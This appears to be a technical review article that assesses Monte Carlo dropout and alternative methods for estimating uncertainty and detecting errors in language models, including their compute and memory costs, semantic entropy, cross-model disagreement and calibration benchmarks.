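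The third and fourth sentences are the best evidence for the method. The model rates faint praise as positive and good financial news as negative, and these two apparent mistakes have the highest variances in both columns. But the probability for the earnings sentence has a mean of 0.215 and a standard deviation of only about 0.035, so practically every pass would label the sentence negative. A user who looked only at the predicted labels would see no disagreement.

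Five hand-picked sentences can't show how often this works, but Doyle also compared variance with errors on held-out reviews. Doyle sorted the reviews into ten groups by variance, and the error rate rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.376. This is a stronger relationship than the number suggests, because a score can't correlate perfectly with errors when most answers are right. If 12 percent of the answers were wrong, for example, a correlation of 0.376 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83.

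Doyle also reports an expected calibration error of effectively zero, on the grounds that the variances closely match the error rates. This is hard to accept as a statement about calibration, because the largest variance in the table is 0.00124, and a classifier with an error rate that low would be wrong about once in 800 sentences.

The correlation may have a simpler explanation. The variance of a probability is largest when the prediction is near 0.5, and those predictions are also the most likely to be wrong. A single ordinary pass already shows how close a prediction is to 0.5, and Doyle doesn't report how well that distance would have ranked the same errors without the other 20 passes.

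## What repeated passes cost

A language model has to run once to give an answer, and MC dropout adds T stochastic passes to that. The extra passes add the same amount of arithmetic whether they run one after another or side by side, but the first takes more time and the second takes more memory.

### Arithmetic and waiting time

A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 17 trillion operations for one pass over a 1,200-token text, and 170 trillion for ten passes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) rate MC dropout's training effort as minimal and its prediction effort as high, while they rate both as minimal for an ordinary softmax probability.

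Running T passes takes T times the arithmetic of one pass, even when they run concurrently. Gal and Ghahramani wrote in 2016 that concurrent passes can be made "resulting in constant running time identical to that of standard dropout", but this holds only if the hardware has room for all T passes at once. *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence* (2018) states more accurately that sampling causes a linear increase in either time or resources.

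Graphics processors (GPUs) often have spare computing capacity when a model is generating text. To produce one token, the GPU must read every weight from its memory, about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, but it does little arithmetic with each weight. Dropout changes the activations, not the weights, so several passes can share one read of the weights. Each extra pass then adds little time until another resource runs short. *SLIM* (2026) tested four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on growing batches of simultaneous requests. Throughput rose almost in proportion to batch size at first, then levelled off well before the memory was full, while each request took longer and longer.

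On a small device, processing time can rise soon after the batch size does. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that Llama 3 took 10 seconds to finish a batch of 32 short texts and 22 seconds to finish a batch of 128. The larger batch took 2.2 times as long, but this was still much faster than running four batches of 32 in turn.

Batching the passes saves less time when the model only processes existing text, as with a multiple-choice question or a fixed answer. The model processes all the tokens of that text in parallel, so a single pass over a long prompt can keep the GPU busy. Ten passes may then take close to ten times as long as one, even when batched.

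### The key-value cache

The main drawback of running passes side by side during text generation is the memory they use. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The layer uses the keys to compute attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

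Take a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16-bit precision, or 2 bytes per number. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) gives the calculation for a model of this shape, Vicuna-7B:

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes per token

For a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, the key-value cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so a text of 1,200 tokens takes 0.63 GB, and ten parallel passes take 6.3 GB. *SqueezeAttention* (2024) puts the weights of Llama-2-7B at about 14 GB, so a 16 GB card would have room for three passes at most, and ten would need more than 20 GB.

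Ordinary sampling takes much less memory and computation because the samples can share the cache for the prompt. *TyphoonMLA* (2025) describes this sharing for methods that explore several lines of reasoning from the same starting text. Suppose the 1,200 tokens are a prompt of 1,000 and an answer of 200. Ten ordinary samples process and store the prompt once, along with ten answers, for a total of 3,000 tokens, or 1.6 GB. Ten dropout passes with masks throughout the network process and store 12,000 tokens, four times as many.

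The passes can't share cached keys and values for the prompt because a mask in one layer changes the vectors from which the next layer computes its keys and values. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) describes the same mechanism in Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, where parts of the attention layers in the upper half of each model were switched off during generation. All the layers above the disturbance stored altered keys and values in the cache, and these affected every later token, even after the disturbance had ended.

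A user could process the prompt once with dropout off, reuse the result in every pass, and turn dropout on only for the answer. This would save a lot of computation when the prompt is long and the answer is short. But it would also change what the score measures, because the dropout masks would no longer affect how the model processes the prompt.

The 6.3 GB is high by current standards. Many newer models shrink the cache by sharing one set of keys and values within each group of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer). *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured cache sizes from 512 KiB per token for LLaMA 7B down to 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B. The table applies these figures, and those from *KV-LTM* (2026) for two more models, to the same 1,200 tokens.

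| Model | Bytes per token | One pass | Ten parallel passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 524,288 | 0.63 GB | 6.3 GB |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 327,680 | 0.39 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 0.16 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,344 | 0.07 GB | 0.7 GB |

The cache affects speed as well as memory, because the GPU has to read it for every new token. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) points out that reading the weights takes the same time for any number of sequences, while the time for reading caches grows with the number and length of the sequences. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights take up about 16 GB, ten passes at 1,200 tokens add only about 1.4 GB of reading to each step, or 9 percent of the size of the weights. A hundred passes at 10,000 tokens would add 131 GB, eight times the size of the weights. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found this kind of limit in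 practice. Even with large batches, the processor spent more than half of its cycles during attention waiting for data from the GPU's memory.

### Measured costs

Sengupta and colleagues report the clearest timings, from the training method that uses BALD to decide when a small model should ignore a larger one. One run through an instruction dataset with OpenLLaMA-3B took 5,520 seconds without dropout scoring and 7,860 seconds with three passes, an increase of 42 percent. Seven passes brought the increase to nearly 98 percent. Each pass added roughly 780 seconds in both cases, so the added time was almost exactly proportional to the number of passes.

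The increase was only 42 percent because a training step already includes a lot of other work, such as updating the weights. Where that work was cheaper, the same three passes weighed more heavily:

| Training task | Added time with three passes |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 42% |
| Chat | 106% |
| Mathematics | 148% |
| Code | 170% |

The method recovers a little of this time by skipping the weight update whenever it rejects a batch. Rejecting 70 percent of batches recovered about 12 percent of the time spent on scoring. Sengupta and colleagues no longer call the overhead modest, and they advise against the method for very large teacher models, long texts or continual updates. They consider the overhead acceptable when training happens once, before anyone uses the model. A user who scores every answer incurs the overhead each time, and without weight updates the passes make up a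 larger share of the total computation.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory needed to answer questions. They fitted Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA adapters and ran them on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, in batches of four questions. For MC dropout, they trained the adapters at a dropout rate of 0.1 and used ten passes. The passes ran one after another, so peak memory was practically the same as for a single ordinary adapter, but answering took much longer.

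All the sampling methods in this benchmark were slow, including a deep ensemble of ten adapters, which also needs ten passes. None was significantly faster than the others. MC dropout's advantage over the ensemble is therefore in training and storage, because it needs one adapter instead of ten. This advantage is smaller than it would be for whole networks, since Samplawski and colleagues report that training an adapter typically took 5 to 20 minutes.

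### Repeating only the last layers

The most direct way to reduce computation is to keep dropout out of the early layers. Everything before the first dropout mask is the same in every pass, so the software can compute it once, store the result and repeat only the rest. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) uses this version of MC dropout to make the comparison with a single softmax output fairer. This method does not help with adapters like those in the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, which sit in every attention layer, including the first.

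Liu and colleagues, who scored Qwen3-4B's solutions to mathematics problems, used five passes and applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 to the outputs of only the last four layers. In a 32-layer model, the computations in layers 1 to 29 would then be the same in every pass and could be done once. Five passes would need 29 + 5 × 3 = 44 layer computations instead of 160, which is 1.4 times the work of one pass. The cache would also shrink, because only the last three layers would need separate keys and values for each pass. For ten passes in the earlier example, it would fall from 6.3 GB to about 1.2 GB.

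In the extreme case, dropout acts only on the final vector, just before the output matrix turns it into logits, so all samples share the whole cache. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, called last-layer dropout a common practice. *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-70B to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one accepts those that fit within the range of its own dropout samples. With five samples, the output layer took 0.17 of a total 104 milliseconds. Comparing the sampled distributions as well brought this to 1.74 milliseconds, or 1.64 percent of the total.

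Applying dropout only to the final vector misses any variation in how the model computed that vector. If the earlier layers have produced a wrong birth year for the organist, masking the final vector can't show that a slightly different network would have retrieved another year. Sampling is also unnecessary here for calculating the variance of a margin, because the one-layer formula gives it exactly.

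Lee and colleagues report that all five samples chose the same token in 98.4 percent of the cases where the distributions were not widely dispersed. They also used each sample to generate whole programs for a coding test. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the five scored between 77.4 and 86.0 percent, compared with 81.7 percent without dropout. At a rate of 0.5, they scored between 64.0 and 78.7 percent. These figures show that moderate dropout at the output does little damage, even in a model not specially trained for it. They don't show that the samples would also agree if dropout were applied throughout the network.

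### Getting a score from a single pass

The substitute that takes the least compute is the entropy of one ordinary pass. To justify it, Sengupta and colleagues assume that every masked network is nearly certain of its own answer. The average entropy of the passes is then close to zero, so BALD is close to the predictive entropy, which the entropy of an ordinary pass approximates. They expect a small loss of precision, but all their reported results use the full dropout score. The assumption fails for a coin toss, where each masked network should be uncertain of the outcome, so entropy from one pass can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

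Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE* (2025), try to keep some randomness without repeating any layers. Their method, MC-FLUE, relies on the fact that neighbouring upper layers of a language model often produce similar vectors. It works as follows:

1. Run the model once and keep the vectors from a range of upper layers whose cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) is at least 0.75.
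2. For each entry of the vector, draw random weights that add up to 1, and average that entry over the layers with those weights. If three layers have the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give 1.02.
3. Turn the mixed vector into logits, and repeat the draw as often as needed.

This took 15 minutes on a sample of reading-comprehension questions with Llama 2 7B. Two methods that generate ten answers per question took 1 hour 16 minutes and 1 hour 47 minutes.

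Gao and colleagues argue that MC-FLUE's samples approximate those of MC dropout. Their proof covers the limit where the layers become identical and the random weights become equal. But with equal weights every draw gives the same vector, so MC-FLUE's variance is zero, while dropout at a fixed rate would still produce some. The argument can at best show that the two averages agree, which isn't enough to support using the samples to measure disagreement. Unlike dropout, MC-FLUE doesn't vary the network's own weights. It measures how much the prediction is still changing from one layer to the next, which may well be a useful sign of a different kind of doubt.

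The reported agreement is also indirect. Gao and colleagues compared the token scores with length-normalised uncertainty, the kind of score Malinin and Gales proposed, and describe the correlation as strong. They report a spread of coefficients on two datasets but no overall figure. They say they calculated this uncertainty by sampling text from one model, so the comparison does not directly test the token scores against dropout.

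### The squared gradient norm

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, replace sampling with calculus. The gradient g of a prediction lists how fast the probability of the answer changes as each weight changes. For small changes, the probability is approximately

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

where θ* is the trained weights and θ a nearby alternative. If the plausible alternatives have covariance Σ, the variance of the prediction is gᵀΣg. Nobody can store Σ for a large model, since it has one entry for every pair of weights. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all the weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. The variance is then proportional to ‖g‖², the sum of the squared entries of g, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it.

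The gradient method took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on four language models, which made it 46 to 107 times faster than methods that generate five or ten further answers. Its advantage over MC dropout would be smaller. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so computing the gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three stochastic passes over a fixed answer. Ten such passes would take only about three times as much arithmetic as the gradient.

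The drawback is the assumption about Σ, which treats weights that training determined precisely and weights it barely constrained as equally uncertain. This discards most of the information a posterior is supposed to contain. Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the training data are usually unavailable and that estimating Σ from other data would bias it towards whatever those data covered. Like BALD, the score is also weak on confident answers, because softmax flattens the gradient of a probability near 0 and 1.

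Grünefeld and colleagues tested the approximation on small artificial problems against Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample a posterior. The rank correlations on classification tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On one problem the correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell as low as 0.66 at intermediate sizes, and recovered to 0.87 with about a million. They expect the correlation to keep rising with size, as their theory predicts, but language models are at least a thousand times larger. They did not compare the score with MC dropout, which they considered inapplicable because their language models had been trained without dropout. As a detector of wrong answers, the gradient norm alone was close to guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

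### Training a model to predict the uncertainty

Developers can also run the repeated passes before deployment. They apply MC dropout to a set of training inputs, record the results, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce them in one pass. In *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020), the student outputs the parameters of a distribution that approximates the spread of the dropout predictions.

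Recording ten passes on each of 50,000 texts takes 500,000 passes. The student then saves nine passes per question, so it takes about 56,000 questions to offset the recording alone. This method therefore suits a busy service better than a research project.

A student classifier with an ordinary softmax output can learn the average of the passes, but it would give 0.5 for both the coin and the organist, so it has to output more than a probability. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) therefore also trains language models to output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probabilities. With two possible answers, this distribution has two parameters. If both are 50, the probability of "heads" has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which suits the coin. If both are 0.5, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.35,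 which suits the organist.

The reported agreement is encouraging but loosely stated. *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence* calls the student's scores "comparable" to those of MC dropout, and the 2025 language-model paper uses the same word for its students and their sampling-based teachers. The 2025 result covers only text classification, and the paper calls it a proof of concept.

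Dropout passes on a new question at least test how the network that answers it responds, whereas a student predicts what those passes would have shown, based on the inputs it was trained on. That prediction is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where a user would most want a warning.

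## Whether disagreement between passes picks out wrong answers

The extra passes are worth running only if they help identify errors that an ordinary run of the model would not. To test this, researchers take answers they know to be right or wrong, rank them from most to least uncertain, and check whether the wrong ones come first.

### What the score has to beat

A single pass without dropout already gives the probability of the model's answer, so a fair test compares the dropout score with that probability. The table shows five invented answers.

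| Answer | Correct? | Probability from one pass | Variance of margin over passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 3 | No | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| 5 | No | 0.55 | 3.0 |

There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. Ranking by probability orders five of the pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, because it rates answer 3, which is wrong, as safer than answer 4, which is right. Ranking by variance orders all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1, so the extra passes would have been useful in this example.

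Another version of the test lets the system withhold its most uncertain answers. If it withholds two of the five, ranking by probability leaves answers 1, 2 and 3, one of which is wrong, while ranking by variance leaves only right answers. Coverage is the fraction of questions the system still answers. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In this example, AURC is 0.20 for the probability and 0.13 for the variance. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when a method gets more answers right, so a lower AURC is evidence of better ranking only if both methods give roughly the same answers.

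Doyle's correlation between dropout variance and errors on film reviews had no such baseline.

### Translation, text classifiers and a hallucination checker

The first tests on language used much smaller models than today's. Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) tried to predict how people would rate translations in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. Probabilities averaged over stochastic passes predicted the ratings better than the probability from one pass, but the variance over passes predicted them less well. Shelmanov and colleagues (2021) and Vazhentsev and colleagues (2022) tried to detect errors by fine-tuned text classifiers. Both groups also developed alternatives that need less computation than repeated passes through the whole network.

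*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a classifier to judge whether a response contains made-up content. With dropout off, the classifier was right on 91.3 percent of 4,500 test responses. Averaging its probabilities over 20 stochastic passes raised this to 93.2 percent, or about 86 more correct judgments. This is useful to someone running such a classifier, but the gain comes from averaging and doesn't show whether the passes disagreed more on the responses the classifier misjudged. Dropout is also applied to the classifier, so disagreement between passes can't measure the epistemic uncertainty of the model that wrote the responses.

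### Feeding the uncertainty back into attention

UAT-LITE, the method of Hossain and colleagues, uses the disagreement inside the network as well as at the output. It works on BERT-type classifiers that have already been fine-tuned, and it leaves their weights unchanged:

1. Run the text several times with dropout on and record each token's embedding in every pass.
2. Take the standard deviation of each entry of the embedding over the passes, and average these into one uncertainty U for the token.
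3. Multiply the attention logits that point to the token by exp(−λU), with λ normally 0.5. (Attention logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into attention weights.)
4. Average the output logits over the passes.

Hossain and colleagues intend the multiplication to make the network rely less on unstable tokens, but it does so only when the attention logit is positive. If U is 0.2, the factor is 0.905, so a logit of 2 becomes 1.81 and the token loses some attention, while a logit of −2 becomes −1.81 and the token gains some.

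It is also unclear what U measures. By the one-layer formula, the standard deviation of an embedding entry under its own mask depends on the dropout rate and the size of the entry, not on the rest of the sentence, so a word would get nearly the same U in a clear sentence as in a confusing one. The second posted version of the paper reports some evidence for U, a rank correlation of about 0.41 with the BALD score on one dataset. But it also reports that multiplying all the embeddings by a constant largely reshuffled the ranking of tokens by U, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.23 between the old and new rankings.

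Hossain and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. SQuAD 2.0 asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive. The first version of the paper gives these expected calibration errors:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
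| Ordinary BERT | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.117 |
| MC dropout at 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.051 | 0.094 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.038 |

UAT-LITE cuts the average error by the 20 percent given in the abstract. Plain MC dropout achieves about 70 percent of that reduction without changing the attention, and does better than UAT-LITE on SST-2. Temperature scaling does better than both on every task. Hossain and colleagues reply that temperature scaling only adjusts the output, so users can apply it on top of UAT-LITE. That is true, but the argument for UAT-LITE then has to be based on something other than calibration, such as ranking.

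### Two versions, two results

The large improvement in ranking reported in the first version almost disappears in the second. Both rank answers by the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the AURC for each.

| Dataset | Version | Ordinary BERT | MC dropout | UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | First | 0.164 | – | 0.053 |
| MNLI | Second | 0.145 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | First | 0.447 | – | 0.289 |
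| SQuAD 2.0 | Second | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.318 |

The numbers that the first version lists as coverage at confidence thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 can't be coverage. Lowering a threshold can only let more answers through, yet the ordinary model's number on SQuAD 2.0 falls from 0.507 to 0.505 when the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The numbers look much more like accuracy on the most confident 90, 80 and 70 percent of the answers.

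If so, the ordinary model was right on 50 percent of the most confident nine-tenths of its answers, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. Even if it got every remaining answer right, its overall accuracy would be only 55 percent (0.9 × 0.501 + 0.1). UAT-LITE was right on 69 percent of its most confident nine-tenths, so its overall accuracy must have been at least 62 percent. The two systems therefore gave different answers, although the paper describes their accuracy as comparable. Much of the gain in AURC probably came from a weak baseline rather than from better ranking.

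In the second version, the ordinary model is right on about 70 percent of its confident SQuAD 2.0 answers, and the gain nearly disappears. On MNLI, UAT-LITE and plain dropout both do slightly worse than one ordinary pass. Neither method ranks answers reliably better than the ordinary model on four other datasets that differ from the training data. Plain dropout has a lower AURC than the ordinary model on one of them, by 0.002, and UAT-LITE on none.

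A fixed threshold can make dropout look better than it is. On MNLI, the ordinary model gave 39 percent of its answers a probability above 0.9 and was right on 88.2 percent of those. Plain dropout gave only 30 percent of its answers a probability above 0.9 and was right on 89.8 percent of those. But averaging over passes makes most predictions less confident, so the same threshold selects a smaller and easier group. Raising the ordinary model's threshold would do the same. Dropout has no advantage in AURC, which compares the methods at equal coverage.

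The second version is better evidence because it includes plain dropout and a sound baseline. However, the confidence in these tests comes from the averaged prediction. Hossain and colleagues did not rank the answers by logit variance or BALD, which could have performed better or worse.

### Tests on generated text

For text generated by large language models, the usual alternative to Monte Carlo dropout is semantic entropy. The user samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers give an organist's birth year as 1620 and three give 1680, the entropy is 0.61 nats, regardless of how the answers are worded.

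The next table compares semantic entropy with a score that uses only the probability of one answer. The figures for Llama 3.2 3B come from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), and those for Mistral-7B from *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Questions | AUROC, probability of one answer | AUROC, semantic entropy |
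|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.664 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.656 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedicalQA | 0.690 | 0.688 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.660 | 0.637 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of eight datasets | 0.572 | 0.584 |

Semantic entropy was much better than the probability in one case and about equal to it in others. Some of the variation is chance, because Hamidieh and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset, which gives an AUROC in this range a standard error of about 0.05. But the difference on TriviaQA with Llama is too large to be explained by chance. Even though semantic entropy was designed for generated text, its advantage depends heavily on the model and the questions, so a good result for dropout on one dataset would be weak evidence that it works well in other cases.

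Nobody seems to have systematically run the corresponding comparison for MC dropout on large models. Hamidieh and colleagues compare their score with fifteen others on Mistral-7B, and none of them uses dropout. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, survey dozens of uncertainty methods for language models. Among those that use token probabilities, they list one that uses MC dropout, and its developers evaluated only its calibration. Several methods on the same list change the weights in other ways, for example with ensembles of LoRA adapters, and their developers did test how well these methods rank errors.

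A useful comparison would give each method the same amount of compute, not just the same number of runs. Ordinary samples can share the cache for a long prompt, so on long prompts ten dropout passes would have to beat semantic entropy with more than ten samples to be worth using.

### Agreement on a false answer

Disagreement can expose an error only if some passes avoid it. Suppose many websites have copied the same mistake and give the organist's birth year as 1680 instead of 1620. A model trained on them might give 1680 a logit margin of 6 over 1620. If the margin has a standard deviation of 1 across masks, a mask would have to shift it by six standard deviations to change the answer. Every pass then returns 1680 with high confidence, so both BALD and the variance of the probability are close to zero.

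The passes can agree on a wrong answer because they all come from one trained network. A mask removes some units, but the rest still carry what the network learned in training. If the error is stored in enough places, every pass will repeat it. Dropout is better suited to finding answers that depend on a few units.

This is only partly a failure of dropout as an approximation. A true posterior would also assign high probability to 1680 if nearly all the training data gave that answer, because the evidence would be plentiful but wrong. Other errors come from one developer's choice of data, from later fine-tuning or from chance in training, and a separately trained network might not make them. Dropout misses many of these errors too, because it samples only networks close to a single solution.

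Sampling text from one model has a similar weakness, but the two methods may fail on different questions. If a margin averages 6 with a standard deviation of 5 across masks and is roughly normally distributed, about 12 percent of the masks would reverse the answer. Sampling from the ordinary network would produce the other answer only about 0.25 percent of the time, so ten samples would almost certainly agree. Dropout passes may therefore disagree even when all the samples are identical. The most useful thing that a comparison of dropout with semantic entropy could measure is probably how often large models show this pattern on their wrong answers.

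### Asking models from different companies

Hamidieh and colleagues compare separate models to try to avoid shared errors. They argue that nearly identical models, such as copies of one model with added noise, will stay close to the original even when the original is wrong, so the measured uncertainty will be too small. The same argument applies to dropout masks that barely change the answers.

They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each was developed by a different company. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh describes this as the easiest way to get models that are diverse but still credible, and says that it worked better than more complex approaches. The method needs only the text of the answers:

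1. Draw two answers from each of the five models.
2. Turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair of answers.
3. Compute the total uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the target model's answers and those of the whole set.
4. Compute the target model's own inconsistency, which is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. The difference between the two is the cross-model term, which Hamidieh and colleagues treat as epistemic uncertainty.

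Suppose the target model always outputs 1680, so its answers have a similarity of 1 to each other, and their average similarity to the set is 0.6. Its own inconsistency is 0, but the total uncertainty and the cross-model term are both 0.4. For "name a fruit", the similarity might be 0.7 in both comparisons. The total uncertainty and the model's own inconsistency are then both 0.3, and the cross-model term is 0.

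For a fair comparison, Hamidieh and colleagues drew ten answers in each case, either two from each of the five models or all ten from the target. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged which answers were correct. The total score had a higher average AUROC than the model's own inconsistency on all ten tasks. With all models and tasks pooled, it scored 0.746 against 0.707. Some of the individual results were much further apart:

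| Model and task | Own inconsistency | Cross-model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.548 | 0.682 | 0.736 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.552 | 0.815 |
| Mistral, CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.458 | 0.800 | 0.819 |
| Llama, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.727 | 0.346 | 0.626 |

The cross-model term is often a poor score by itself. It helps most on confident errors, which repeated runs of one model miss. Hamidieh and colleagues found that even among the most consistent 5 percent of answers, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. The CoQA result is less certain than it looks, because Mistral got 95 percent of those 100 questions right, leaving about five errors to rank.

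The result for Llama on mathematics shows how the method can fail. If the target model is right and weaker models give various wrong answers, their disagreement raises the uncertainty assigned to the right answer. The cross-model term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, and worst where each had its own strengths. Open-ended tasks are also a problem, because two good summaries of the same article can differ in meaning without either being wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues also acknowledge that models trained on similar data may share mistakes. For example, all five models could learn the same false birth year if it had been copied across the web.

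Total uncertainty can help even when the target model is stronger than the others. It still beat the target's own inconsistency when the target was Qwen2.5-32B and the other models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it also raised the AUROC for two older commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These experiments show that using separate models catches errors that repeated sampling from one model misses. This supports the shared-error argument, but only indirectly for dropout. A direct test would score the same answers with ten dropout passes through the target model and check which of the model's confident errors went undetected.

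### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model may show internal signs of uncertainty even when every sampled answer gives the same wrong result. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question put to a small Qwen2.5 model. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so their semantic entropy was low, but the model's internal vector lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

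To measure how common such traces are, Liang and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The first used information about the meanings of 20 sampled answers. Each later classifier kept the previous one's inputs and added another: first the token probabilities, then the vectors passed between layers (hidden states), then the separate contributions of attention and feed-forward layers. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, which has obscure factual questions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions.

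| Information available | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Adding token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Adding hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Adding separate contributions | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Adding the hidden states helped most on the two sets of open questions, and particularly with confident errors. The improvement was fairly small, though, and smaller still for the base version of Qwen and for Llama 3.1 8B. Sampled answers already contain most of the information these classifiers could use. Unlike semantic entropy and MC dropout, the classifiers also needed labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so their scores show what information is available rather than what an untrained method would achieve.

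Dropout could in principle expose some of this hidden information. A mask changes the hidden states, and the logits might then shift more for a weakly encoded answer than for a strongly encoded one, even if the most probable token stays the same. Logit variance would capture that shift, while a comparison of the final texts would not. But Liang and colleagues did not test dropout, and a large shift may also reflect only large activations.

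A method that compares repeated runs can fail when the runs are too similar. INSIDE, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers are spread, fell to chance level on MMLU because the answers are single letters and the samples produced nearly identical hidden states. Dropout would avoid this problem because its masks change the hidden states even when the answer is one letter. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a good way to test dropout against sampling. A supervised classifier on the hidden states of one ordinary pass would be a strong third method to compare.

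## Calibration, and behaviour on data unlike the training data

Several comparisons on models with billions of parameters include MC dropout. They use multiple-choice questions and report expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log likelihood (NLL), but not how well disagreement between passes ranks wrong answers above right ones. ECE and NLL depend only on the averaged prediction, so they don't use the variance across passes.

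A calibration result, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether the spread across dropout masks can identify errors. Suppose that a model's answers have an average margin of 6 across masks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on right answers and 1.5 on wrong ones. The averaged probabilities are about 99.7 and 99.3 percent, so the ECE is nearly what it would be without dropout, even though the variance of the margin would identify every error. If the masks instead add the same large amount of noise to every question, averaging lowers the confidence of an overconfident model and improves its ECE, but the variance doesn't help find the errors.

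### Methods that fit the noise to the data

The comparisons are between MC dropout and newer methods that also produce varied versions of a LoRA adapter. In MC dropout the user chooses the dropout rate, while the newer methods learn from the data how much each part of the adapter should vary.

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from an adapter fine-tuned in the ordinary way. It puts a Gaussian distribution around the trained adapter weights, with covariance

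Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the inverse of the prior variance. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit and wide where the loss is nearly flat. A linear approximation of the model then converts Σ into a distribution over logits. The gradient-norm score of Grünefeld and colleagues uses a similar linear approximation but treats all weights as equally uncertain.

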